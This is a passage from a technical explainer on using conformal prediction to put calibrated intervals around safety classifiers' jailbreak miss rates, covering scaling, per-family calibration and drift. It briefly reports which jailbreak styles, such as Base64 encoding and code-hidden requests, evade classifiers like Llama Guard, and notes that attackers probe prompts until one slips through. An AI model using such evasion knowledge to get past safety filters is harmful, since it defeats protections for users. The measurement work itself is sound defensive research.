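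The tail probabilities follow from counting. Coverage is below 85% when the half-width is smaller than the error size that 15% of all batches exceed. For that to happen, at most 9 of the 100 calibration residuals can exceed that size, although each has a 15% chance of doing so. The binomial probability of 9 or fewer is 5.5%. The same calculation for other sizes, always with a 90% target, gives:

| Calibration batches | $k$ | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
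|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Collecting that many is easy when each point is a single prompt, but would take many years when each point is a weekly batch. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same problem in engineering, where calibration data are expensive and become even scarcer when users want a separate interval for each part of an aircraft. They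 argue that guaranteeing average coverage is wrong when a developer will use only one interval. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise treats the lower tail of the Beta distribution as the chance of a bad calibration set, which the usual guarantee does not control.

With 100 batches, coverage has a 45% chance of being below the 90% target. A developer who finds this unacceptable can use a larger residual. Using the 95th smallest reduces the chance to about 6% and, under the example's normal distributions, widens the interval from 8.9 to about 10.6 points on either side. The extra width seems reasonable if a release decision depends on the interval. The ordinary version is probably good enough for a routine weekly forecast.

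Results for several new batches are also linked, because all of them depend on the same half-width. The chance that the intervals for the next two batches both cover is

$$\frac{91 \times 92}{101 \times 102} \approx 81.3\%$$

so even a perfectly valid method will miss at least one of the two almost a fifth of the time. Over a longer run, the share of batches covered varies more than the Beta distribution alone implies, because the run itself is finite. It follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows. For the developer's next 50 batches, its standard deviation is about 5 points.

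### Ties

The results so far assume that no two residuals are equal, which is often false for error rates. The rate of an encoded batch with 50 harmful prompts can only be a multiple of 2%. If the prediction is 20%, the residual must be 0, 2, 4 points and so on, and many of the 50 encoded batches will share a residual with another batch.

Ties between residuals never push average coverage below the target, but they can push it well above. Suppose a much better classifier misses each harmful prompt independently with probability 1% and is tested on batches of 50, and the predictor always predicts 1%. A batch with no misses has a rate of 0% and a batch with one miss has a rate of 2%, so both have a residual of 1 point. Together they make up 91% of batches. The next possible residual is 3 points. With 100 calibration batches, the half-width is 1 point about 60% of the time and 3 points nearly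 all the rest. Coverage is 91% in the first case and almost 99% in the second, so it averages about 94%, above the 91% limit that holds without ties.

Lei and colleagues note that breaking ties at random restores the upper limit. To do this, one attaches a random number to every residual, including the new batch's, and uses it to rank equal residuals. But two people with the same data could then report different intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates say that practitioners usually skip this step. For a safety measurement, the extra caution from skipping it does little harm.

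The interval has to include its endpoints, because in the example above, with a half-width of 1 point, every batch it covers lies exactly on one of them. Rounding in software can make equal residuals differ slightly, so that a covered batch is counted as uncovered. Working with whole counts of misses, or allowing a tiny tolerance, prevents this.

### Upper bounds

A developer usually worries that the false negative rate will be higher than expected. A one-sided bound uses the whole 10% allowance for error on the high side. The procedure is the same except that the residual is now the actual rate minus the predicted rate, so batches that did better than predicted have negative residuals. The developer adds the 91st smallest signed residual to the prediction to get the bound. The rank argument still applies, since it works for any number computed in the same way from each batch.

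Under the example's normal distributions, the 91st smallest signed residual would be about 6.7 points. The developer could then state, with 90% coverage, that the miss rate will be at most 16.7% on the next role-play batch, or at most 26.7% on an encoded batch. The upper ends of the two-sided intervals were higher, at 18.9% and 28.9%.

When miss rates are low, the actual rate may exceed the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval more than 5% of the time, so it is unsafe to treat that end as a 95% upper bound. A batch with a predicted miss rate of 3% can come in at most 3 points below the prediction but 10 or 20 points above it, so nearly all of the rates outside the interval may be above it, which is the dangerous side. If the developer wants limits on both sides, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that computes each end separately from signed residuals. With 100 batches and a 5% allowance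 per side, each end uses the 96th smallest of its own residuals (actual minus predicted for the upper end, predicted minus actual for the lower). The lower limit can be useful because a miss rate far below the prediction may mean that the labelling has gone wrong.

A company may set the limit first, for example by deciding to release a model only if its classifier misses less than 20% of role-play jailbreaks. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggested running the procedure in reverse in such cases, starting from a fixed range and finding the confidence it supports. If the predicted rate is 10%, the developer counts the calibration batches whose rates were less than 10 percentage points above their predictions. If there are 95, the confidence that the next role-play batch will stay under the limit is about 95/101, or 94%. Because the count pools both families, this confidence is probably too low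 for role-play batches and too high for encoded ones. Any constant-width interval has the same problem, and scaling each residual by the error expected for its batch can reduce it.

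## Scaling the width to each batch's expected variability

The constant half-width of 8.9 points is too wide for role-play batches and too narrow for encoded ones. Lei and colleagues address this with a spread estimate, a fitted function that gives the expected size of the prediction error from a batch's features. The interval is then wide for batches whose rates are hard to predict and narrow for the rest.

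### Scaled residuals

The procedure changes the constant-width method in only a few places.

1. On the older batches, fit the predictor $\hat\mu$ as before, then fit a spread estimate $\hat\rho$ to the absolute residuals of those same batches. In the running example, $\hat\rho$ can be the average absolute residual in each attack family, which is about 3.0 points for role-play and 5.3 for encoded batches.
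2. Divide each calibration batch's absolute residual by its spread estimate to get a scaled residual. A role-play batch that is 3 points off has a scaled residual of 1.0, and an encoded batch that is 6 points off has one of 1.13.
3. Take the 91st smallest of the 100 scaled residuals and call it $d$.
4. Multiply $d$ by the new batch's spread estimate to get the half-width.

$$R_i = \frac{|Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)|}{\hat\rho(X_i)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \hat\mu(X_{n+1}) \pm d\,\hat\rho(X_{n+1})$$

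If $d$ is 2.06, the interval is 3.8% to 16.2% for a new role-play batch and 9.1% to 30.9% for an encoded one. Under the example's normal distributions, each interval covers about 90% of the batches in its own family. The average half-width falls only from 8.9 to about 8.6 points, so the developer gains little overall precision. The benefit is that the wider intervals go to the encoded batches, whose error rates vary more.

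The rank argument for constant-width intervals still holds when the width is scaled. Since the developer fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\rho$ on other batches, one fixed formula produces all 101 scaled residuals, and coverage is again 91/101 if there are no ties. For this result, the spread estimate must be positive and use only features that the developer knows before labelling, but it need not be accurate. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) give the same short proof in *CLAPS* and point out that a constant spread estimate gives the ordinary interval.

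Lei and colleagues scale by the mean absolute deviation because it exists for some distributions that have no standard deviation, but an error rate always has both. For normal errors the standard deviation is 1.25 times the mean absolute deviation, so switching to the standard deviation would divide every scaled residual by 1.25, reduce $d$ from 2.06 to 1.65 and leave the interval unchanged. Any constant factor in the spread estimate cancels like this, so only the ratios between the batches' spread estimates matter.

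Lei and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated points, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and $2\pi$. The outcome was $\sin x$ plus normal noise whose standard deviation grew in proportion to $x$. They used half of the points to fit smooth curves for the mean and the spread, and the other half for calibration. On 5,000 new points, the scaled intervals averaged 1.105 in length and covered 89.9% of the outcomes, while the constant-width intervals averaged 1.247 and covered 89.7%. The scaled intervals kept coverage near 90% across the whole range of $x$, while the constant-width intervals covered too often at small $x$ and too rarely at large $x$. The noise formula in the paper would give lengths of about 1.6 and 1.9, so the simulation probably used less noise than stated, but this does not affect the comparison.

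When Lei and colleagues repeated the exercise with constant noise, scaling made the intervals slightly longer on average, because there was no variation to adapt to and estimating the spread added some randomness.

### How much a batch's rate should vary

In most prediction problems, we have to estimate the spread entirely from past errors. The spread of a batch's error rate is easier to estimate, because the developer knows how much of the variation comes from the number of prompts.

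Suppose that each batch has its own underlying miss rate $\theta$, which varies between batches with mean $p$ and variance $t^2$, and that the classifier then misses each of the batch's $m$ harmful prompts independently with probability $\theta$. The law of total variance splits the variance of the observed rate $Y$ into the average variance within a batch and the variance of the underlying rates:

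$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{m} + t^2$$

Since $E[\theta^2] = p^2 + t^2$, the expectation equals $p(1-p) - t^2$, and so

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m} + t^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

This example compares two batch sizes for a better classifier than the one in the running example, with $p = 5\%$ and $t = 2\%$. The coverage figures use a normal approximation, and the scaled intervals use the standard deviation as the spread with $d = 1.65$.

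| Harmful prompts | Standard deviation | Coverage of 5% ± 5 points | Scaled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 points | 83% | 0% to 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 98% | 1.5% to 8.5% |

Larger batches narrow the interval only up to a point. At about 119 prompts per batch, chance and variation between batches contribute equally to the spread in error rates. Above that size, most of the spread comes from variation between batches, and even 10,000 prompts would reduce the standard deviation only to 2.0 points. A developer who wants a much narrower interval by then needs features that predict which batches will be hard.

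In the running example, the formula gives 3.8 points for role-play batches and 6.6 for encoded ones. Adding the two variances without the $1/m$ correction gave 6.7 for encoded batches, so the correction hardly matters.

The developer can estimate $t^2$ by subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance of past rates. For role-play batches this is 14.5 minus 2.25, or about 12 squared points. For encoded batches it is about 44 minus 32, which is also about 12. With 50 older batches in each family, the standard error would be about 3 for role-play batches but about 9 for encoded batches, so the encoded estimate could easily be close to zero. If there is no reason to think the families differ in $t$, a shared estimate that relies mostly on the role-play batches is safer.

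The formula leaves out the predictor's own error. When a family has only a few older batches, its average miss rate is uncertain, which makes prediction errors larger. Kim and colleagues handle the same problem in neural networks by adding a variance term that is large where training data are sparse and shrinks as data accumulate. On real datasets, this improved the intervals only modestly over scaling by the noise alone. For a family average based on $k$ older batches, the equivalent is to multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1+1/k}$, which increases it by 22% with two batches and 1% with 50.

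### Where the spread estimate goes wrong

The 90% guarantee over all batches holds even if the spread estimate is poor, provided that the developer fits the estimate without using the calibration batches. But a poor estimate can make the intervals wide overall, or too wide for some batches and too narrow for others.

**No observed misses.** Suppose the classifier caught every attack in the few older batches of some attack family. The estimated miss rate is then zero. The estimated spread is also zero, whether the developer uses residuals or the formula (with $t$ also estimated as zero). The interval for the next batch is 0% to 0%, so a single miss puts that batch's miss rate outside it. Any calibration batch in that family with a miss has an infinite scaled residual, and ten such batches would make $d$ infinite.

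One remedy is to set a minimum spread, and a natural choice is the effect of one miss, which is 2 points for a batch of 50. With $d = 1.65$ the interval becomes 0% to 3.3%, which includes one miss (2%) but not two (4%). Another common remedy is to add a constant to every spread estimate. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, added 1 after rescaling outcomes to have a mean absolute value of 1, and found that this considerably improved results. But Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, warn that a badly tuned constant causes a strong bias where the true spread is small.

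In the running example, the average miss rate is 15%, so copying the choice of Romano and colleagues would mean adding 15 points to spreads of 3.0 and 5.3. The totals, 18.0 and 20.3, are nearly equal. The resulting intervals would cover about 97% of role-play batches and 83% of encoded ones, which is hardly better than a constant width.

The spread estimate learns from the predictor's errors on its own fitting data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Romano and colleagues consider this the more fundamental weakness of scaling. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, and its training residuals then contain very little information about where it will go wrong. Calibration compensates with a large $d$, but the widths no longer reflect how much harder some batches are to predict than others.

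Training residuals that are too small distort the relative widths of the intervals only if some are shrunk more than others, because a common factor would cancel. Uneven shrinkage can occur even when the predictions are simple averages. In a family with five older batches, residuals around the family average are about 18% smaller than the errors to expect on new batches, compared with only 2% in a family with 50. The smaller family would therefore get intervals that are too narrow relative to the larger one's. Predicting each older batch from the others in its family, and fitting the spread to those errors, removes most of the problem.

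**Noise in the spread estimate.** The average of ten absolute residuals from a normal distribution has a standard error of about 24% of its value, which falls to about 11% with 50 residuals. The encoded spread in the example is about 1.75 times the role-play spread, so even a rough estimate is useful. If two families differed by only 10%, the difference would be too small to estimate reliably, and a constant width would probably do better. With few older batches, the variance formula has an advantage over a flexible regression because it requires estimating only $p$ and $t$.

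**Skewed rates.** Scaled intervals are still symmetric around the prediction, but low miss rates have a long tail on the high side. In the earlier example with 50 prompts, suppose the underlying rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2%. The scaled interval of 0% to 11.0% then covers about 93% of batches, and the rest all lie above it.

The normal approximation also fails for the constant-width interval. With 50 prompts, 0% to 10% and 0% to 11.0% both include zero to five misses, so for this distribution the constant-width interval also covers 93%, rather than the 83% in the table. Reducing the half-width from 5 to 4.9 points would exclude both zero and five misses, and coverage would drop to about 75%. For small batches and low rates, the developer should check which whole numbers of misses the interval includes.

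A one-sided bound avoids some of the problem. The developer divides each signed residual by its spread and takes the 91st smallest result. Under the example's normal distributions, the upper bound would be about 14.9% for a role-play batch and 28.5% for an encoded one, compared with 16.7% and 26.7% at constant width. The constant-width bound would understate the risk from encoded batches, where the classifier is expected to make more errors.

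**Reuse of the calibration batches.** Fitting the spread on the calibration batches breaks the guarantee. Suppose a rule sets each batch's spread to the residual of the most similar calibration batch. For a calibration batch, the most similar one is itself, so every scaled residual equals 1 and $d$ is 1. The interval for a new batch then covers its error rate only if the new residual is no larger than its nearest neighbour's, which happens about half the time. Less extreme models reduce coverage in the same way, but by less. The minimum spread, any added constant and the decision whether to scale must likewise come from the older batches.

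### Why coverage for every kind of batch is out of reach

Scaling gives 90% coverage for each kind of batch if dividing the prediction errors by their true spread leaves the same distribution for every kind. Real errors seldom meet this condition exactly. If the developer's spread estimate for encoded batches were 20% too low, calibration would raise $d$ to keep overall coverage at 90%, but the intervals would cover about 94% of role-play batches and 86% of encoded ones.

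*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in particle physics, where neural networks replace slow calculations of how particles scatter. The common, easy cases mostly determine $d$, but physicists care most about the rare cases at high energies. A safety team has a similar problem if the attack family it fears is rare.

Better modelling can reduce the unevenness, but no method can give useful intervals and also guarantee 90% coverage at every value of a continuous feature for every distribution of batches. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method has this guarantee and the feature is the classifier's mean score on the batch. For any score, such as 0.317, and any miss rate, such as 70%, we can change the distribution slightly so that one batch in a million has exactly that mean score and miss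 rate.

Under the original distribution, a score of exactly 0.317 had probability zero, so after the change every batch with that score has a miss rate of 70%. The promised interval for that score must then contain 70% at least nine times out of ten. But a record of a few hundred batches would almost never include one of the added batches, so the method would nearly always receive the same data as before. Its interval for that score must therefore contain 70% almost as often under the original distribution, and any shortfall from nine times in ten shrinks to zero as the added batches are made rarer.

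The argument works for any other miss rate. The interval must contain each rate from 0% to 100% with a probability of at least 90%, so its average width must be at least 90 percentage points. A rule that ignores the data and returns 0% to 100% nine times out of ten, and an empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

A weaker guarantee has a similar problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked for coverage of $1-\alpha$ (say, 90%) in every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, however the subgroup is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most a share $\alpha$ of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

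For subgroups of at least 10%, the developer would need 99% coverage overall, and with 100 calibration batches the half-width would equal the largest residual. For subgroups of at least 5%, the developer would need 99.5% coverage overall, and a finite interval would require at least 199 calibration batches.

Barber and colleagues argue that a patient cares about coverage for similar patients, not for arbitrary groups of dissimilar ones. Restricting the guarantee to a simple class of subgroups makes useful intervals possible. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) also proves guarantees for a relaxed form of local coverage. With 100 batches, though, few are close to any given new one, so the most practical subgroups are a handful of attack families.

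### Calibrating each family separately

The impossibility proof does not apply to a feature with only a few values, such as the attack family. The developer can use Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates within each family, so that a role-play interval depends only on role-play batches. If all the batches are exchangeable, so are those within a family, and the usual rank argument applies within each family. With 50 calibration batches per family, each half-width is the 46th smallest residual in that family, and coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%, for both role-play and encoded batches.

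This guarantee is stronger than any that scaling provides. In the experiments in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), coverage from group-wise calibration stayed centred on the 90% target, while coverage from methods calibrated on all the data at once could be far above or below it.

Calibrating each family separately leaves fewer batches in each calibration set. Suppose the 100 batches came from ten families with ten batches each. Each family's half-width would then be its largest residual. Coverage would average 10/11, or 91%, but it would vary with the particular ten batches used, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and an 11% chance of being below 80%. Dubey and colleagues found group-wise calibration hard to use for this reason, since the regions where their networks failed contained few calibration points.

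Dewolf and colleagues study a compromise that forms the groups from the spread estimate. The developer could rank the 100 batches by expected spread and calibrate the lower (steady) and upper (variable) halves separately. Each half has enough batches for calibration, and coverage is guaranteed for each half as a whole, though not for every family of batches within it. The developer has to set the cutoff between the halves using the older batches.

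The developer can also combine scaling with grouping by dividing each residual by the spread from the variance formula and then taking a separate $d$ for each family. With grouping alone, if role-play batches ranged from 50 to 1,000 prompts, the family's single half-width would again be too narrow for small batches and too wide for large ones. Combining the two is probably the best choice for the running example, because 50 batches per family are enough to set each $d$ and the formula accounts for batch size.

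### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression, a method from Romano and colleagues, first estimates the two ends of the interval directly, without using residuals around a mean. For a 90% target, the developer fits one function to the 5% quantile of the miss rate and another to the 95% quantile. A standard regression can do this with a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for an estimate one point too low and 0.05 for an estimate one point too high, so the fit settles where about 95% of the rates lie below it.

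The fitted ends $\hat q_{lo}$ and $\hat q_{hi}$ have no coverage guarantee of their own, so the method corrects them with the calibration batches. The score for each batch is

$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{lo}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{hi}(X_i)\}$$

which is positive if the rate is outside the fitted range and negative if it is inside. Suppose the fitted range for encoded batches is 10% to 32%. A batch with a miss rate of 36% scores 4 points, and one with 14% scores −4. If the 91st smallest score is 1.5 points, the final interval is 8.5% to 33.5%. If the fitted ranges had been too wide, the 91st smallest score would be negative and the interval would shrink.

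The interval can extend further above the typical rate than below it, which suits skewed miss rates. Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public datasets with 20 random splits each and a 90% target. Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% for every method in this table, so the lengths are comparable:

| Underlying model | Constant width | Scaled residuals | Conformalized quantile regression |
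|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

Part of the gap may come from the added constant of 1 in the scaled version, which makes its widths more similar. In a separate simulation with outliers, scaling barely shortened the intervals. The average lengths were 2.91 for constant width, 2.86 for scaled residuals and 1.99 for conformalized quantile regression. A version of conformalized quantile regression that controls the error on each side separately had lengths of about 1.6 on the 11 datasets, still shorter than those from scaling.

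These results may not carry over to 100 weekly batches. With 50 older batches in a family, only two or three lie beyond each of the two quantiles, and a flexible model cannot learn much from so few. The variance formula uses what the developer already knows about batch size, which quantile regression has to learn from data. Romano and colleagues also found that their random-forest version covered too often on two datasets of Facebook comment counts. They attributed this to ties among the scores, and ties are also common among miss rates from small batches. Scaling seems the better starting point for the running example, but quantile regression becomes more attractive with a thousand batches or more.

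### Published uses

*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026), from Salesforce, is the closest published application to safety evaluation. It puts intervals around automated quality scores for document summaries. A language model answers 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about a summary, with the number depending on the quality it is judging, such as coherence or fluency. A model made of decision trees then uses the answers to predict a human rating from 1 to 5. Scaled residuals give each predicted rating a 90% interval, so a developer might see "3 to 5" instead of only a 4.

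Nguyen and Ghose used half of the data for fitting, 10% for calibration and 40% for testing, and kept all the data on any one summary in the same part. They report coverage "quite close" to 90%. They also flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the yes-or-no answers at random, and the intervals grew wider as they flipped more. This is a good sign, since a spread estimate should be larger for unusual inputs, but the flipped answers had no human ratings to check coverage against. The test used only one dataset, and each interval is for the rating of a single summary, so the test did not include the variation in batch size that matters for error rates.

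Other work on language models scales errors or scores in similar ways. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) divides each error by the width of the interval that the model gave, because the quantities range from proportions to values in the thousands. It flags any group with fewer than 15 calibration points as too small. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) divides each score by an estimate of its upper quantile for that input, which directly targets the part of the distribution that determines the interval.

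Two papers come closer to the running example, one in its subject and the other in its unit of prediction, but neither scales intervals for a classifier's error rate. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies conformal guarantees to detecting jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts whether systems steered by camera images, such as a simulated racing car, will stay safe. It groups predictions into bins and puts a conformal interval around the average safety probability in each bin. This resembles predicting the error rate of a batch, but the method ranks absolute deviations without scaling them.

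As of December 2026, no published work appears to use scaled conformal intervals for the error rates of safety classifiers. The coverage proof applies to these error rates as it does to any exchangeable data, but it is unknown how much the method narrows the intervals on real jailbreak batches.

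## Judging whether past batches still resemble the next one

The developer's interval is guaranteed 90% coverage only if the next batch is exchangeable with the 100 calibration batches. Drift breaks exchangeability because a batch's date then helps predict its error rate. Coverage may still be 90%, or it may fall close to zero, depending on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

Known attack families may appear in a new mix. If the change is only covariate shift, past batches from a family are still a good guide to new batches from that family.

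When an attack family is new, the developer has no past batches from it to compare with the next one. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways in which an attack can be new to a safety classifier. A jailbreak may put a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical notation. Or a request in ordinary wording may involve a harm that the classifier was never trained on, as when a bank's customers ask for help with gambling. The security company Sangfor, which uses the system that Ming and colleagues describe, dealt with 15 new threats in two months of 2026. If the developer's record grows by one batch from each family per week, it spans 50 weeks, and more than 80 new threats would arrive in that time at Sangfor's rate.

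The classifier itself may change if its developer retrains it or moves its threshold. Some classifiers also use the internal states of a language model, and the model's maker may update it. Responding to one change can cause another. For example, the system in Ming and colleagues retrains its classifier in response to each new threat, and the classifier went through six updates in the study.

Attackers may also try variants of a prompt until one gets past the classifier, then reuse it. The content of the next batch then depends on what the current classifier misses, so past batches will understate the error rate on the next one even if the attackers' methods and the classifier have stayed the same.

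### When scaling survives a new mix

Under one condition, scaling alone protects coverage against a new mix. Suppose the batches are independent of each other. Let $F_g(d)$ be the probability that a batch from family $g$ has a scaled residual of at most $d$, and let $w_g$ be that family's share of new batches. For a given multiplier $d$, coverage on the next batch is

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_g w_g\,F_g(d)$$

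If the scaled residual has the same distribution $F$ in every family, each term contains the same $F(d)$. The shares add up to 1, so coverage is $F(d)$ for any mix. The 101 scaled residuals are then independent draws from one distribution, even if their batches come from different families, and the usual rank argument gives coverage of 91/101. This argument only requires the scaled residuals to be exchangeable, so it holds even though the batches no longer are.

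The running example meets this condition under its normal distributions. If encoded batches rise to three quarters of the total, scaled intervals still cover about 90% of batches, while constant-width intervals cover 86%. If attackers stop using role-play entirely, constant-width coverage falls to 82% and scaled coverage stays at about 90%.

A change in the mix of test data can also make constant-width intervals cover too often. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates outcomes whose standard deviation is $1+x$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the calibration data. When small values of $x$ became more common in the test data, coverage of a constant-width 90% interval rose to 94.6%. The half-width stayed at 2.51, although 2.13 would have been enough for 90% coverage on the new mix. Dividing each residual by $1+x$ would have kept coverage at 90%, because the scaled residuals have the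 same normal distribution for every $x$.

Dewolf and colleagues proved that the condition holds when outcomes follow

$$Y = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for every kind of case. That distribution can have any shape, including a skewed one. The estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can even be wrong in certain ways. A constant factor in the spread estimate cancels, and predictions that are off by the same multiple of the spread everywhere do no harm either. For example, predictions could be half a standard deviation too low in both families, or 1.9 points for role-play batches and 3.3 for encoded ones. Calibration would widen both intervals in proportion. This works only for errors that were already present in the calibration batches.

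To test the effect of a wrong spread estimate, Dewolf and colleagues simulated normal data with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean and sorted the test cases into three equal groups by variance. Constant-width intervals covered 95% of the low-variance group, 90% of the middle group and 86% of the high-variance group. Intervals scaled by the true standard deviation covered about 90% of each. They then used a faulty formula that greatly overestimated the variance of some low-variance cases, and sorted the cases by this estimate. The scaled intervals now covered 89%, 90% and 93% of the three groups. Constant-width intervals covered 90.5% of every group, but only because sorting by the faulty estimate had mixed low-variance and high-variance cases. A developer should therefore check coverage by attack family or another known feature as well as by estimated spread.

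Miss rates meet the condition only roughly. A batch of 50 prompts with a 1% miss rate nearly always has zero or one miss, so rescaling can't make its errors resemble those of a batch of 400 with a 10% miss rate. Moderate departures from the condition reduce coverage only slightly, though. If the spread estimate for encoded batches is 20% too low and those batches become three quarters of the total, overall coverage falls only to 88%.

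The developer can test the condition on older batches by plotting the distribution of each family's scaled residuals and comparing the curves near the 90% point. With 50 older batches per family, each family's 90% quantile has a standard error of about 12% of its value, so the comparison will reveal only large differences. Calibrating each family separately protects coverage against a new mix even if the two families' scaled residuals have quite different distributions, provided that each family has enough batches.

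### How much coverage a change can cost

Neither scaling nor separate calibration helps if the errors within a family grow. Suppose a family's errors were normal and its interval extended 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the prediction, for 90% coverage. Let the spread then grow by a factor $r$, and let the average rate move $b$ old standard deviations above the prediction. The new coverage is

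$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-b}{r}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.645-b}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The same calculation for a one-sided upper bound replaces 1.645 with 1.282 and drops the second term.

| Change since calibration | Two-sided interval | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 73% | 80% |
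| Spread doubles | 59% | 74% |
| Rates half a standard deviation too high | 86% | 78% |
| Rates one standard deviation too high | 74% | 61% |
| Rates two standard deviations too high | 36% | 24% |
| Spread doubles and rates one old standard deviation too high | 53% | 56% |

A small rise in the average error rate reduces a two-sided interval's coverage only slightly, because more batches land above its upper end but fewer fall below its lower end. An upper bound has no lower end, so nothing offsets the extra batches above it. A developer who cares most about unexpectedly high miss rates will usually want the upper bound, even though a rising miss rate reduces its coverage more. In all these cases, the loss of coverage is at most the total-variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.

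In the earlier example, a new style of role-play prompt raises the average miss rate from 10% to 18%. If rates still vary as much from week to week, the scaled interval of 3.8% to 16.2% covers only about 32% of role-play batches, and almost all the rest lie above it. If half the batches are still role-play and the encoded half hasn't changed, overall coverage falls to about 61%.

The constant-width interval, 1.1% to 18.9%, still covers about 59% of the role-play batches. It does better only because it was already wider than necessary for role-play. Scaling removes this extra width, which would have kept some of the batches inside the interval despite the drift, so a developer who adopts narrower intervals has more reason to watch for changes.

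### Families the record does not contain

For a family with no past batches, the spread estimate has to come from other families. The variance formula bounds the part of the spread due to chance, which for a batch of 50 prompts is a standard deviation of at most 7.1 points, whatever its miss rate. But the formula also needs the amount by which the family's underlying miss rate varies between batches, which can be measured only with data from that family.

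The prediction at the centre of the interval is usually a bigger problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful prompts and 300 jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. The model missed 28% of the plain prompts, 50% of the SmartGPT jailbreaks, 80% of the Code Chameleon jailbreaks, which hide the request in computer code, and 88% of the prompts encoded in Base64. If the developer predicted 15% for a new family because that is the average over known batches, the half-width would have to be 65 points to reach a rate of 80%. The developer would have no reason to choose an interval that wide based on past role-play and encoded batches.

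*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an even wider range for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model reads. Biswas set one threshold for each of three detectors on a standard benchmark and kept it fixed. Their false negative rates ranged from 1% to 97% across kinds of attack.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. When the data were split at random, which makes the test cases exchangeable with the calibration cases, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every dataset. The study then tested a mild shift and a hard one. Under the mild shift, the new data mostly fell within the same range as the old but in different proportions. Under the hard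 shift, the methods had to predict for conditions with little or no past data, such as concrete older than any previously tested, ships faster than any in the record or a new type of engine fault.

| Conformal method | Random split | Mild shift | Hard shift | Average width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% of the outcome's range |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
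| Scaled residuals | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

Scaling did best under both shifts, but under the hard shift it achieved its coverage with intervals that spanned two thirds of the outcome's range on average. That coverage averaged 75% but ranged from 32% on one dataset to 100% on another.

The spread estimates came from a Gaussian process, a model whose estimated spread grows with distance from its training data. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly nearby points are related. Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by performance on past data. Switching from the default kernel to the chosen one reduced the scaled intervals' coverage from 100% to 54% on naval engine data and raised it from 25% to 72% on building heating data. The old data contained no information about errors in the new region, so the width there depended mainly on the choice of kernel.

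More tuning did not help. Settings that improved results on past data also tended to improve them on the test data for random splits (correlation 0.33) and the mild shift (0.40), but there was almost no correlation under the hard shift (0.04). A developer likewise cannot find the right spread estimate for an unseen attack family by comparing candidates on old batches.

The developer should treat the first batches of a new family as having no valid 90% conformal interval and report their measured error rates with ordinary confidence intervals. Once the developer has set aside nine labelled batches for calibration, the family can have its own conformal interval, though a rather unreliable one.

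### Ten months of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can also drift gradually. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Chance in which jailbreaks appeared cannot explain such a rise if the jailbreaks are independent. The dataset has about 390 attacks a month, so at a true rate of 0.2% the monthly rate would have a standard deviation of

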